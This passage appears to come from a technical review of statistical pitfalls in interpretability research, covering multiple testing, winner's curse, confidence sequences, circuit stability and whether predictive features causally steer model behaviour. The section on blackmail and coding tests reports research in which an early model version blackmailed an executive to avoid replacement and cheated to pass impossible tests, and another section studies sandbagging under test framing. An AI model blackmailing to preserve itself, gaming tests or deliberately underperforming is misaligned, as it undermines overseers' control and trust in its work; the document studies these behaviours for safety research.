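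The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way, and tests of SAE features may be neither. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* avoids this requirement by using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect, so a large one is evidence of an effect. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values controls the false discovery rate however the features are related, and the researcher can stop at any sample size. Khera removed 89 candidate features from GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task and found significant effects for six.

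Khera also tested the same data with knockoffs, the method of *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), and found no features that passed. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that preserves its correlations with other features but adds no information about the outcome. To pass, the real feature has to predict the outcome better than its copy. This result doesn't contradict the one from Khera's removals, because knockoffs test whether a feature predicts the outcome, while removals test whether it influences the outcome.

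### Why the best setting looks better than it is

The estimated effect at each layer and coefficient is the true effect plus an error. Choosing the largest estimate favours settings whose errors happen to be large and positive, a bias known as the winner's curse.

Suppose 20 combinations of layer and coefficient all have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, about the same as in the earlier 30-prompt example. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 20 estimates will be about 19 points on average, so the 20-point effect in that example would be unremarkable if it were the largest from 20 settings.

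The settings usually share the same unsteered outputs, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest estimate would average about 13 points. If every setting truly raised the rate by 10 points, the same bias would make the best one seem to raise it by about 23.

### Fitting, choosing and testing on different prompts

To avoid this bias, researchers can divide the prompts into three groups. They fit the direction on the first, choose the layer, coefficient and tokens on the second, and test the chosen setting once on the third. Prompts from the same template should go in the same group, because otherwise the test prompts may be near copies of those used to choose the setting.

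Splitting the prompts also reduces the number of tests to correct for. A researcher could screen all 50 features on the second group and test only the best five on the third. The Bonferroni threshold would then be 0.01. If all eight changes were in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.008, which meets this threshold. However, each group has fewer prompts.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares ways to extract steering vectors. For each of five random splits, it chooses the layers and steering strength on validation questions and scores them on separate test questions. The preferred extraction methods still raised steering success by 0.20 to 0.41 in all three models, so choosing the best settings on the test data can't explain the advantage.

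Even when settings are chosen on separate data, a comparison between steering directions can be biased if one of those directions was used to choose the settings. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects five neighbouring layers on its training data by steering with a difference-of-means direction. It then compares that direction with others at the same layers, and acknowledges a mild bias towards the direction used to choose the layers.

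Data splits can also overlap. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge to make them less sycophantic. They chose each steering coefficient on one set of questions, then tested it unchanged on three sets of 150 questions. Between 12% and 15% of the questions in each test set had also appeared in the tuning data for another run, and the effect of this overlap is unknown. All three test sets also came from the same 300 questions, so a role with a significant effect in all three had not passed three independent tests.

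Kelkar and colleagues also had to choose which roles to report. In their headline result, three critical roles achieved on average 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B. They left out two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, partly because these needed opposite signs in the two models. Including both would lower the Gemma average to 59%. Splitting the questions can't correct for this choice, but the paper gives the omitted results in full, so readers can recalculate the average.

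For SAE features, researchers may have to split the data before training the SAE. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its data to train SAEs, 20% to name the features and 20% to test them by removing them. Of 405 features tested alongside controls with similar activity, 45% (about 182) passed, compared with 0.5% (about two) of the controls. Perhaps 1% of the passing features therefore passed by chance, assuming that the controls behave like features with no effect on their named concept.

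Researchers need to label any analysis they devise after seeing the test results. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured interventions on another 1,755. They still call their steering comparisons descriptive, because they also used the second set to scale the steering strengths.

A fresh set of prompts removes the winner's curse only if the measurements are unbiased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that the bias can remain after the data are split when outcomes come from a predictive model. A language-model judge could cause the same problem in steering. If the judge scores repetitive text as the behaviour, the strongest coefficient may score highest on the second group of prompts and score well again on the third.

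### Comparing the best result with the best that chance produces

When there are too few prompts to split, researchers can use all of them and repeat the search on data with no real effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this for attention heads. It first scores every head on pairs of prompts. It then randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each pair's score, averages the scores for each head and records the highest average, repeating these steps 5,000 times. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of these maxima. In Gemma 2 2B, 29 heads met this threshold.

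A test on the maximum can also account for correlation between candidates. For 50 independent, normally distributed results, the threshold in a one-sided test is about 3.1 standard errors above zero, almost the same as with Bonferroni. If the 50 results were copies of one another, the threshold would fall to 1.6, while the Bonferroni threshold would stay at 3.1. To preserve the correlation, the researcher has to reverse the same pairs for every candidate.

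In a steering experiment, the researcher can run the whole sweep of layers and coefficients on each of 99 random directions, record the best effect for each, and compare the tested direction's best effect with those 99. This gives a fair p-value if the random directions are suitable controls, but the estimated effect at the chosen setting is still too large.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much the scope of a search can affect the significance of a result. Four attention heads important for a task were all among the 38, out of 192, with the highest text-copying scores. Randomly shuffling the scores produced this result with a probability of 0.0013. Allowing for the choice of the best of three scores and three cutoffs raised the probability about tenfold, to 0.0133, which is still significant.

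### Checking results before the experiment ends

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the sample size is fixed in advance. If the researcher checks after every batch and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, each check adds another chance of a false positive. When there is no real effect, two equally spaced checks give a false-positive rate of about 8%, ten give about 19%, and with unlimited checks the interval will eventually exclude zero.

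A confidence sequence consists of one interval for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. A researcher can therefore stop sampling at any point, for any reason. Asiaee uses such sequences in Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), a framework for measuring the results of interventions on a network.

CIF needs a score between 0 and 1 for each test, where a test is one input with one intervention. The score might be agreement between a simplified network and the original, or the normalised recovery defined earlier. For a number of tests $n$ fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average score is within

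$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, the researcher needs $\ln(40)/(2\times0.1^2)=184.4$, or 185 tests.

A steering effect on one prompt can range from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as a range from 0 to 1. Estimating the average treatment effect to the same margin therefore takes four times as many tests, or 738 pairs of outputs. Correcting for many candidates requires a smaller increase per feature. A Bonferroni correction for 50 features replaces $\delta=0.05$ with 0.001, which raises the original 185 tests per feature to 381.

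To turn Hoeffding's interval into a confidence sequence, Asiaee divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ a share of

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ however long the experiment runs, but the interval is wider. After 185 tests, the margin is about 20 points instead of 10, and reaching 10 points takes 889 tests.

### Betting against possible values

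Hoeffding's interval has the same width whether the scores vary widely or are all identical. Asiaee therefore also uses betting sequences, which become narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible mean $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that $m$ is wrong. After $n$ scores $B_1,\dots,B_n$, the capital is

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big[1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big],$$

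where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the next score. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% interval therefore contains every value of $m$ for which the capital is below 20.

If every score is 1 and the gambler bets against a mean of 0.9, the largest bet that Asiaee allows, 0.5, multiplies the capital by $1+0.5\times0.1=1.05$ per test, and the capital passes 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's procedure takes 64 tests because it starts with a bet of zero and increases it as evidence arrives. The Hoeffding sequence takes 889 tests to rule out the same mean.

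### Looking for failures without biasing the average

After seeing a few failures, a researcher may want to test more interventions like them, but a simple average would then overstate the failure rate. CIF draws interventions from a mixture,

$$q=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q,$$

where $\Pi$ is the original distribution and $\tilde q$ concentrates on likely failures. It multiplies each score by $\Pi/q$, so that interventions drawn too often count for less.

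Suppose 90% of interventions are of a common type that fails 5% of the time, and 10% are of a rare type that fails half the time. The true failure rate is 9.5%. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\tilde q$ selects only the rare type, the mixture draws the rare type 37% of the time and the raw failure rate is about 22%. Weighting each rare-type result by 0.10/0.37 and each common-type result by 0.90/0.63 brings the average back to 9.5%.

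In Asiaee's experiments, adaptive sampling, which learns from past failures, did not clearly reduce the number of tests needed. It took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor simplified network was below 70% fidelity, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling, and 3,800 to show that a better one was above 90%, compared with 1,217. These medians come from only five runs each. The weights make adaptive sampling safe, but these results give little reason to use it for estimating an average.

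### Results on MNIST and GPT-2 Small

Asiaee applied both kinds of confidence sequence to the experiments described earlier, on simplified networks that recognise MNIST digits and on attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Each run continued until the lower end of the sequence passed a chosen threshold or the budget ran out.

| Tested object | Estimated score | Threshold | Tests with Hoeffding | Tests with betting |
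|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST network with half of one layer removed | 99.0% | 90% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Same network | 99.0% | 95% | 6,888 | 252 |
| 13 heads in GPT-2 Small | 97.2% | 90% | 1,875 | 102 |
| Same 13 heads | 97.2% | 95% | over 2,000 | 357 |
| 3 heads in GPT-2 Small | 96.4% | 90% | over 2,000 | 110 |
| Same 3 heads | 96.4% | 95% | over 2,000 | 840 |

The MNIST results in the table are for the milder swaps, with a swap probability of 10%. When the probability was 50%, no simplified network reached the 90% threshold.

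Betting can also detect differences that Hoeffding cannot. Two ways of simplifying the MNIST network differed by 3.3 points under the stronger interventions, which exceeded the 1.6-point margin with betting but not the 6.7-point margin with Hoeffding.

Most of the large reductions in the number of tests came from scores that were almost always close to 1. When the estimate was 91.7%, just above the 90% threshold, betting needed 4,725 tests. Steering outcomes are often more mixed, so betting may not reduce the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in a steering experiment.

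Asiaee also checked that the guarantee holds when a researcher checks the results repeatedly. In 500 simulated experiments, the researcher checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting interval contained the true value at the stopping point in 96.6% of the experiments, and the Hoeffding interval did so in all of them.

### How much a discovered circuit depends on the data

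A search can also return a circuit instead of one best feature. A circuit is a set of connections in a network that researchers believe carries out a task. To find one, they estimate the effect of changing each connection, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the connections with the largest effects.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when this process is repeated. They studied three tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, subject–verb agreement, and completing a sentence with a later year than the one it mentions. The models were GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. For each task, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search again on each.

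They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The averages were:

| What changed | Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
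| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Prompts reworded | 0.80 | 15% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not reword the subject–verb prompts. But an average of 0.56 means a circuit found on one sample may lack many of the connections found on another. The Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2 Small.

Part of the variation comes from the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but a small change in score can still move a connection near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

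The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each circuit with a typical one. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on the task with years and 0.071 on the Mary-and-John task. The task with years gives better evidence, because the Mary-and-John circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. On the task with years, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, even though some had few connections in common. Accuracy therefore couldn't be used to tell which of them described the model's actual mechanism.

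Changing the strength of the intervention had a similar effect. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token representations, the circuits they found in GPT-2 Small changed with the amount of noise. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2, within a tested range of 0.01 to 5.

They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. They also recommend justifying the search settings, trying others, and varying the strength of the intervention. They tested only one family of gradient-based methods, but they expect other methods to have the same problem because those also average noisy scores and apply a cutoff.

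The same check would suit a steering study. The researcher would repeatedly resample the prompts, refit the direction, and choose the layer and coefficient again. If layer 18 is chosen in 95 of 100 repetitions, the choice of layer is stable. If the chosen layer keeps varying between 10 and 25, the data don't support a claim that the feature acts at one particular layer, even if steering at the original layer works on new prompts.

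## Do features that predict a behaviour also change it?

Researchers usually pick a feature because its activity correlates with a behaviour. In some published experiments, changing the features that best predict the behaviour also has the largest effect on it, but in others, changing an accurate predictor has almost no effect.

### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found close agreement between prediction and causal effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and then removed the main directions of variation in activations on emotionally neutral text.

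They then wrote 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, comparing the logits of the answers A and B. From the choices they calculated an Elo rating, the rating used in chess, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. In separate prompts, they measured how strongly each emotion vector was activated on the words describing an activity. Across activities, the correlation between this activation and the Elo rating was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

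For the causal test, the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered only one. They added an emotion vector to the tokens describing those activities at several middle layers, with a strength of half the average activation length. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would turn an even choice into one that the activity wins 77% and 15% of the time, respectively. Across the 35 vectors tested, a vector's steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with its earlier correlation with preference.

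Measuring the outcome requires no judge, and asking about each pair in both orders prevents a bias towards answering A from favouring either activity. But the 35 vectors are not 35 independent tests, because the main direction of variation among them has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. If steering changed only how pleasant an activity seemed, pleasant emotions would raise its rating, unpleasant ones would lower it, and the overall correlation could still be high. The result is better evidence about pleasantness in general than about any particular emotion.

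*World Properties without World Models* (2026) challenges the evidence that such vectors represent emotions in any deep sense. It used static word vectors, which are the same for a given word in every context, and averaged them over stories written in a similar way. These averages could also identify a story's emotion, even when the topic was new or the writer had been told not to name the emotion. This undermines part of the evidence from detection but does not affect the steering results, because static word vectors do not produce any behaviour that steering could change.

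### Blackmail and cheating on coding tests

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes two tests on more serious behaviour. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It reads that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. Adding that vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

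The second test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as adding up a list of numbers within too short a time limit. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the task, and fell once the tests passed. Again, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

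In both tests, a vector that was active before the behaviour also increased it. Since "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, a general disturbance can't fully explain the results. But opposite effects don't confirm that the labels are right, because on GLM-5 a vector about which shelf a book goes on also both increased and decreased blackmail.

Pleasantness explains these results less well than it explains the preferences. Subtracting the vector for "nervous", an unpleasant emotion, made blackmail more common, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Adding the "anger" vector at moderate strength also made blackmail more common, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. An experimenter who measured only the blackmail rate would have concluded that strong anger improved the model's behaviour.

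The steered text did not always show the emotion. Subtracting "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

### A direction that detected test framing

A researcher tested whether a direction for evaluation awareness drives sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) in Llama 3.1 8B, and got a negative result. To find the direction, the researcher framed each question either as part of a test or as real use, in both a benchmark layout and a natural one, and took the difference of means between the two framings.

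The direction worked as a detector. On new framings with matched layouts, its AUC was about 0.81, compared with about 0.64 for random directions and simple cues such as prompt length. Performance depended heavily on the layer. Layer 24 reached 0.99 on familiar framings but only 0.64 on new ones, while layer 12 reached 0.90 on new ones. The main test used layer 12, which was selected for its better generalisation under a rule fixed before any steering.

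The model then answered 300 multiple-choice questions under a prompt that induced sandbagging, at nine coefficients from −2 to 2. Accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower at 2 than at −2. The researcher expected a drop, but had required it to be at least 5 points and larger than those produced by 24 random directions. With so few controls, the tested direction had to beat all of them to pass, and the comparison gave a p-value of 0.20.

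This is weak evidence that the direction has no effect. Even the strongest steering barely changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and the researcher limits the conclusion to the strengths tested. The model was also instructed to answer badly, which it could do without representing that it was being tested, so its behaviour may not have depended on the direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given no such instruction, and suppressing its evaluation awareness did lead to some misaligned actions.

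The direction also couldn't predict which questions the model would sandbag (AUC 0.54). Two methods for identifying those questions agreed on only 82 of 153, so there may have been no stable label to predict. The direction predicted a situation rather than a behaviour, so its failure to change the behaviour is less surprising.

### Regression slopes and steering effects

Guo and colleagues compared how well many SAE features predicted a behaviour with how much they influenced it, in four models and on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the SAE feature ranked first for this task by a statistical importance score hardly changed that probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing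 the results, but the overall figures show the same pattern.

For each feature, they fitted a line that predicted the log-probability of the correct answer from the activation's projection on the feature at the last token. If the association were causal, the slope of this line would be the change in output per unit of steering. They then steered by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction and measured the actual change per unit. They also calculated a prediction from the network's gradient,

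$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top\nabla F(h)\big],$$

where $\Delta(h)$ is the change to the activation and $\nabla F(h)$ gives the sensitivity of the output to each coordinate. The last two columns below show how often each method predicted the sign of the effect of removing a feature.

| Model | Regression slope divided by actual steering effect, median | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, regression |
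|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | about 130 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 270 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 400 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 300 | 97% | 35% |

The first column is for features with large slopes. For those with high importance scores, the slope was still typically 20 to 35 times the gradient's prediction.

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and zeros were common, so the sign results don't show that the regression usually predicted effects in the wrong direction. For about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient predicted an effect but the regression predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last token, the only one the regression used.

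Other activations that vary with the feature are a major source of the gap between the regression slope and the effect of changing the feature. In the digit-adding network, for example, a regression of the output on the idle unit has a slope of 1 when the digits are independent, but changing that unit has no effect. Curvature also contributes. If an activation is always −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, the fitted line has a slope of 1, while the local slope at both points is 3. In the experiments, each source's contribution was typically 0.4 to 0.9 times the size of the regression slope.

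The gradient predicted small steering effects almost perfectly, as expected, since a gradient is defined by the effect of a very small step. At a steering strength equal to a feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient still correctly identified the candidate with the largest effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for the importance score and 1 for the regression slope. At five times that strength, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half the size of the actual effect for most features.

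Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing an activation. In one of the paper's examples, an activation is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the output is its square divided by 4. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 in half the cases, an average change of −0.5. The regression predicts this change exactly, while the gradient predicts −1. To find the effect of a large change, a researcher still has to make the change and measure the result.

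### A toy network with known features

No one knows the true features of a real model, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them. The network represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained SAEs on the compressed activations, matched each true feature to the closest SAE direction, and counted the feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.90.

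A good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching coordinates were never active when their feature was present, even though the matches were geometrically almost perfect (cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998). A deliberately poor SAE recovered 18 features, three of them with inactive coordinates. Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure for the poor SAE, up to 77%, but this comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 matched pairs, including pairs that missed the 0.90 standard.

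The five coordinates are inactive because an SAE coordinate's strength cannot go below zero. Suppose feature A moves an activation to 1 and feature B moves it to −1 along the same line. An SAE coordinate for this line has strength $\max(0,h)$, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Removing the coordinate when B is present does nothing, because its strength is already zero, but pushing the activation to −1 along the line produces B. When Bal steered with the five directions using the correct sign, each changed its target 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

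These coordinates steer their feature very well, even though they are useless for detecting it. Researchers usually worry about the opposite case, in which coordinates detect a feature but don't steer it. Someone who screened for coordinates that are active when a concept is present would have discarded these.

Geometry was still informative in most cases. Among the active coordinates, the cosine correlated with the logarithm of how selectively removal affected the target, at 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only seven met a looser standard of 0.5, and one of those was inactive. The 95% Wilson interval for one in seven is about 3% to 51%, so the rate of inactive coordinates in real SAEs remains almost unknown.

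### Clinical hazards that a model missed

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate internal signals can help correct errors. They used 400 patient cases, 144 of which physicians had labelled as hazards, such as drug interactions and obstetric emergencies. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the 144, yet a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues tried to make the model flag the 79 hazards it had missed without losing the 65 it had caught. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts.

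| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
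| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The interventions at layers 22 and 23 use nearly the same method, as each adds a difference of means between caught and missed hazards. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction gave a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction gave a net loss of 6, so the layer 23 direction probably has some effect. There was no random control at strength 10.

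Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that steering can't turn into action. The evidence for near-perfect knowledge is weaker than it looks. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only whether a physician had written the case would already reach an AUC of 0.83, because

$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\tfrac{132}{144}-\tfrac{68}{256}\Big)=0.83.$$

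Some of the probe's 0.982 AUC may therefore reflect style. Basu and colleagues also subtract the model's 45% detection rate from this AUC to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two measure different things, because only the detection rate depends on the choice of threshold.

The outcome labels are another problem. They came from a keyword search for warnings, which missed advice phrased in the third person, such as telling a nurse to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the unsteered detection rate from 45% to 73%, which suggests that the model had caught about 40 of the 79 hazards labelled as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered outputs equally and so doesn't bias the effects. But if steering only changed the phrasing from third to second person, the search would have counted that as a correction.

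They also sorted the cases into caught and missed using sampled outputs, but used greedy decoding when steering with these two directions. Some cases could therefore have switched labels without any steering, which might explain the equal gains and losses at strength 1.

The SAE result is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. But intervening on random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak, or may not have worked at all. Testing whether a much stronger intervention garbled the text would have shown whether the changes were reaching the network.

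### The dispute over steering with SAE features

AxBench, the benchmark described earlier, measured detection and steering for the same concepts, which Wu and colleagues drew from published labels of SAE features. Each method had to recognise texts containing a concept and then steer answers towards it, with steering scored on the 0 to 2 scale.

| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering score |
|---|---:|---:|
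| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Across the eight methods that use an internal direction, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only 0.29. The two SAE rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same SAE and steering method. Choosing features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

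The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the probe steers less than half as well. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation is $(s+n,\ n)$, where $s$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated variation. The best detector is $(1,-1)$, because it cancels $n$ and leaves $s$. But increasing $s$ moves the activation along $(1,0)$, so steering with $(1,-1)$ also reduces the second coordinate, which does not depend on $s$. A difference of means recovers $(1,0)$ if the average of $n$ is the same in examples with and without the concept.

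Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the problem is the choice of features, because researchers had been steering with features that mostly describe the input. They gave each SAE feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text, and an output score, for whether it has an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features scored high on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times better, enough to match supervised methods.

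In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reached a partly different answer. They labelled SAE features in Gemma 2 9B using posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag with the features that were active on posts with that tag and on few others. On the AxBench scale, steering with the best matches scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but below prompting. They had also filtered the features by output score, but removing this filter made little difference. A feature's association with a topic, when measured well, was therefore a good guide to its effect.

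They suggest that AxBench got worse results partly because it used a single steering strength for every feature. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably explains little of the difference.

The choice of features explains more of the difference between the two results. AxBench sampled concepts from the whole list of labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches from each Stack Exchange forum. When they steered with 100 random features under their published labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. Features chosen by their method did better than random ones even under the published labels. The two results can both be right, because AxBench estimates how well a typical labelled feature steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen show that a carefully chosen minority steers well.

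Their topics may also be easier. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original labels, which suggests that the model or the judge understood the tags better. They also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method.

The judge adds some noise to all these scores. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking, which earned 1.5 out of 2. With a "training" feature, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge rated the concept as absent, so the overall score was zero.

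### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. The correlation of 0.85 in the emotion study reflects the order and spacing of the steering effects, but not their size. It would have been the same if every effect had been a hundredth as large. Guo and colleagues compared sizes, and a regression slope can be hundreds of times too large even when the effects are ranked well.

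Their rankings were poor too, but they ranked a narrower set of candidates. Sofroniew and colleagues chose emotions to cover the range from strongly negative to strongly positive correlations with preference. Guo and colleagues compared features that had all passed a test for association with the same task. Narrowing the range weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. If $r$ is the correlation in the full set and the spread of the predictor shrinks to a fraction $u$, a linear relationship with constant scatter gives

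$$r'=\frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

If the correlation between how well features predict a behaviour and how much they change it is $r=0.85$ across all features, it falls to 0.47 among features whose prediction scores have a third of the original spread. Prediction may therefore be good enough to separate promising features from hopeless ones but still be a poor way to choose among the promising ones.

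The tasks also differ in how specific a change they require. A stated preference has no correct answer, and a general push towards "pleasant" is enough to change it. To correct clinical errors, the model must warn about the cases it missed without adding warnings to harmless ones. A single vector applied to every case pushes them all the same way, however well the activations separate the missed cases from the harmless ones.

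The strength of the interventions varied just as much. The emotion vectors were half as long as a typical activation, Guo and colleagues' main steering test used tiny steps, and the sandbagging experiment hardly disturbed the model. Results at one strength may not carry over to another. For example, adding the AI-disclaimer feature in Qwen made disclaimers rarer, and so did subtracting it.

No study has yet varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would be to choose a single task and a few hundred features covering the full range of predictive accuracy, steer each feature at several matched strengths, and report both the ranking and the size of the effects on new prompts.
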